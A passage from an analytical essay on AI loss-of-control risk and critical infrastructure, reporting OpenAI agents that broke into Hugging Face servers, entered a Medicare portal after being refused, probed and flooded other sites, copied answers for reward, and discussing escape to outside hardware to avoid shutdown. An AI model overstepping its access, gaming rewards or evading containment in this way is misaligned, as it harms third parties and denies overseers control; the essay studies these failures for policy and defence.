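The earlier warnings matter more for the argument about small failures. Axios reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and agents go onto the internet without permission. The small failures came first, as the optimists expect, and people saw them, but testing continued and the break-in followed two weeks after the alert. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of these signals could have led to an earlier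 response.

Outsiders have examined only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the missed signs of May and June or the discovery on 19 July. The public depends on OpenAI's own account for those.

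OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but OpenAI had left them off to measure everything the models could do. Utilities also switch protection off during tests, maintenance and emergencies, when an unexpected action is most likely.

### The Medicare portal

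OpenAI discovered the second incident because the break-in at Hugging Face led it to search the records of billions of training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found that in June an agent had entered a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then, at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, got into the Medicare statistics portal, where it read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. It also reports that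 OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

About three months passed between the incident and its public disclosure. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia read the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

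This incident also had forerunners. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes two attempts in late May that the research group Transluce identified. In one, an agent that couldn't get photographs from a University of New Mexico digital library looked for weaknesses in the site and, after failing to get in, flooded the server with requests. In the other, an agent probed a public data site called Data USA. Both attempts failed, and nobody appears to have learned from them before the June incident.

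OpenAI changed its procedures afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information. It is also reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. Kwon said this let the company tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. If OpenAI keeps reporting this quickly, it will be a large improvement on the 83 days between the Medicare intrusion and the email.

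The table sets both incidents beside the older government cases. Days count from the start of the harm.

| Case | Start | First to notice | Responsible body aware | Public aware | End of the practice or intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, within 5 days | OpenAI recognised its own agents on day 9 | Day 5 for the break-in, day 10 for OpenAI's part | Within days |
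| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by day 54 | Services Australia read the email on day 84 | Day 97 | Apparently the same day |
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | Claimants and their lawyers | By April 2015, when claimants sued | By April 2015 | August 2015, after 22 months |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | Government lawyers, in late 2014 | Before it began | By the end of 2016 | November 2019, after more than four years |

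Of the four failures, Robodebt's was detected earliest, since lawyers found the fault before the scheme had harmed anyone. It still lasted the longest because the government was counting on the money. Nobody at OpenAI gained anything from having an agent inside a Medicare website, so nothing prevented a repair once people knew. An AI controller that a region relied on for electricity could combine the weaknesses of both cases. Its harm might stay hidden in records that nobody reads, and its owner would have reasons to keep it running even after someone discovered the harm.

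The intrusions also left evidence that made a search possible months later. A controller that quietly gives one valley less power than another leaves records too, but someone has to suspect the pattern before searching for it.

### Careless testing or lost control

Security specialists have objected to calling these agents rogue. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in test environments with extremely lax security. He says they communicated with one another because they had been rewarded for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence.

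Stuart Russell interprets the same events differently. He told a conference in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening and that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reports. He said such events had so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets.

Russell and Misra disagree less than it seems. Like Misra, Russell explains the break-in by the task: OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam, so they took the answers from another company. Neither account depends on an AI system having ambitions of its own. They disagree about whether to call this a loss of control, which depends on the definition. The incident qualifies under the European code because people could not reliably direct the agents, but not under the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained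 control. Stix and colleagues would probably class it as a deviation unless the costs turn out to be far higher than anyone has reported.

If negligence was to blame, that partly supports the optimists, because people know how to fix lax security. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives to use them. But negligence is also one reason failures go uncaught. If a leading AI company with its own security team failed to act on an alert, a small water utility is unlikely to do better.

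Stronger containment would also leave part of the cause in place. OpenAI's investigation found that in one training run, agents increasingly exploited parts of their environment when the proper tools did not work, and that some received positive rewards after doing so. One copied the answer it was supposed to work out and got full credit. This fits Misra's view that the agents behaved as OpenAI had trained them, but it also means that behaviour learned in training could recur wherever containment has a gap.

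Experts also disagree about whether people could still switch such an agent off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests in the Gulf News article that an agent could arrange to run on somebody else's hardware, where its developer could no longer shut it down. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considers that completely unrealistic for now, because few places in the world have the huge data centres that the most capable models need. His argument is convincing for the largest models of 2026, but it would weaken if smaller models became as capable, and it doesn't apply to harm that an agent does before anyone tries to switch it off.

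Incident counts are weak evidence here. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But the centre tracks reported incidents, and many more people were looking for them after the news from Hugging Face, so the increase may partly reflect closer attention.

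Leo Simonovich of the equipment maker Siemens Energy argues in POWER, a trade magazine, that utilities should treat the escapes as near misses, which may be the most apt reading for them. He writes that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it. He leads a business that sells industrial security, so he stands to gain if utilities worry, but the Medicare dates support his point that discovery is slow. Services Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI wrote to it.

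### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the supplier of such a system must document it, show that it is robust, monitor it after sale and report incidents. The design must let trained people oversee the system and, where relevant, include constraints that the system cannot override. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before that date generally come under them only after a significant change in design, so a utility that installs a controller in 2027 could run it for years outside the rules.

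Applied as written, the Act should catch a safety system that is badly tested or that staff cannot override. But its definition of a safety component is narrow. The preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A program that dispatches generators or chooses whose power to cut may fall outside that description. The Act also requires some operators to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights, which might include considering who would be left without heating, but it exempts critical infrastructure.

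The Act covers AI that decides on public benefits. But its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula might not have counted as AI.

The Medicare dates show a weakness in incident reporting, which is that the deadline depends on the supplier noticing the failure. A supplier must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. Australia is also moving towards mandatory reporting. Its government accepted the findings of a rapid review on 10 November. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the 18 recommendations include mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed periods, and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Infobae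 notes that the government's statement gives no deadlines or penalties and does not define an out-of-control model.

A strict reporting law could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the record. The threat of prosecution might shorten that earlier period by encouraging companies to look for failures, although it could also discourage them from looking too closely.

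The leaders of Finland and Norway have called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on models that fail, according to Hindustan Times. These rules could keep a dangerous agent away from utilities, but they would not have prevented either of the summer's incidents, because both happened before release, while OpenAI was training or testing the models.

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers operational technology directly but is voluntary. Besides its advice on human approval and manual operation, it recommends sending data out of the operational network instead of giving outside AI systems standing access to it, so that an agent that exceeded its task could not operate a breaker. A utility that followed the guidance would also notice if it was gradually losing the ability to run without AI. It would not necessarily learn that an engineer was consulting a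 public chatbot without telling anyone, or that a recommendation was safe for the equipment but dangerous for some customers.

### Preparing for a failure

Nobody can yet reliably measure what AI models are able or inclined to do, so Stix and colleagues propose controlling the models' surroundings instead. They recommend limiting a system's deployment context (the task it does and where), its affordances (the means it has to affect the world) and its permissions (what it is allowed to do with those means). Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their report, lists steps for each.

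For example, a utility might want an agent to find out why a substation keeps raising alarms. It would first classify the control room as a high-stakes context and trace which other systems a mistake could affect. It would then ask whether the agent needs each tool and what else someone could do with that tool. Finally, it would grant only the permissions the job requires, perhaps letting the agent read maintenance records but not change settings. The agent could still give bad advice, but it could not carry out that advice itself.

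The method works well against agents that go beyond their task, as long as something outside the agent enforces the limits. The Medicare portal had refused the agent's request, but the refusal did not stop the agent. The method is much weaker when the harmful action is the task itself. A program that rations electricity in a shortage must have permission to cut people off, and reducing its permissions will not make it choose the right people. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to widen all three limits over time. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction or misaligned action could set off a disaster, and they recommend emergency plans for it.

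In the RAND report on emergency planning, Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write clear procedures for escalating a warning and practise them regularly. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. They also want containment measures that people can apply quickly and adapt, but warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

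Such plans could have helped in both incidents. A written threshold for stopping an evaluation might have changed what the on-call staff decided on 27 June, and a known contact in Canberra would have been better than an inbox that staff checked once a day. But an emergency plan works only if somebody recognises an event as an emergency, and a slow harm like Robodebt never produces such an event. Narrow controllers also fall outside the report's subject, because it defines loss of control in terms of general-purpose AI.

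A warning scale might help people recognise trouble earlier. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. The paper lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in new conditions, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The levels run from 0, with no indicators seen anywhere, to 5, where control has broken down and corrections no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 begins with isolated incidents in real use.

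The scale would have been useful in late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents accessing the internet without permission. That was a clear case of unauthorised acquisition, and a rule tied to a warning level could have required a senior review. The levels fit the later break-in less well, because it began in a controlled test and ended on another company's production servers.

For a grid, most of the seven indicators would show nothing. The last two could apply to a trained controller whose behaviour changed in a freeze or after an update. But the program that cut off the old houses was pursuing the goal its owner had given it. It did not scheme, deceive anybody, acquire anything or drift, so the institute's scale would have stayed at level 0 all night.
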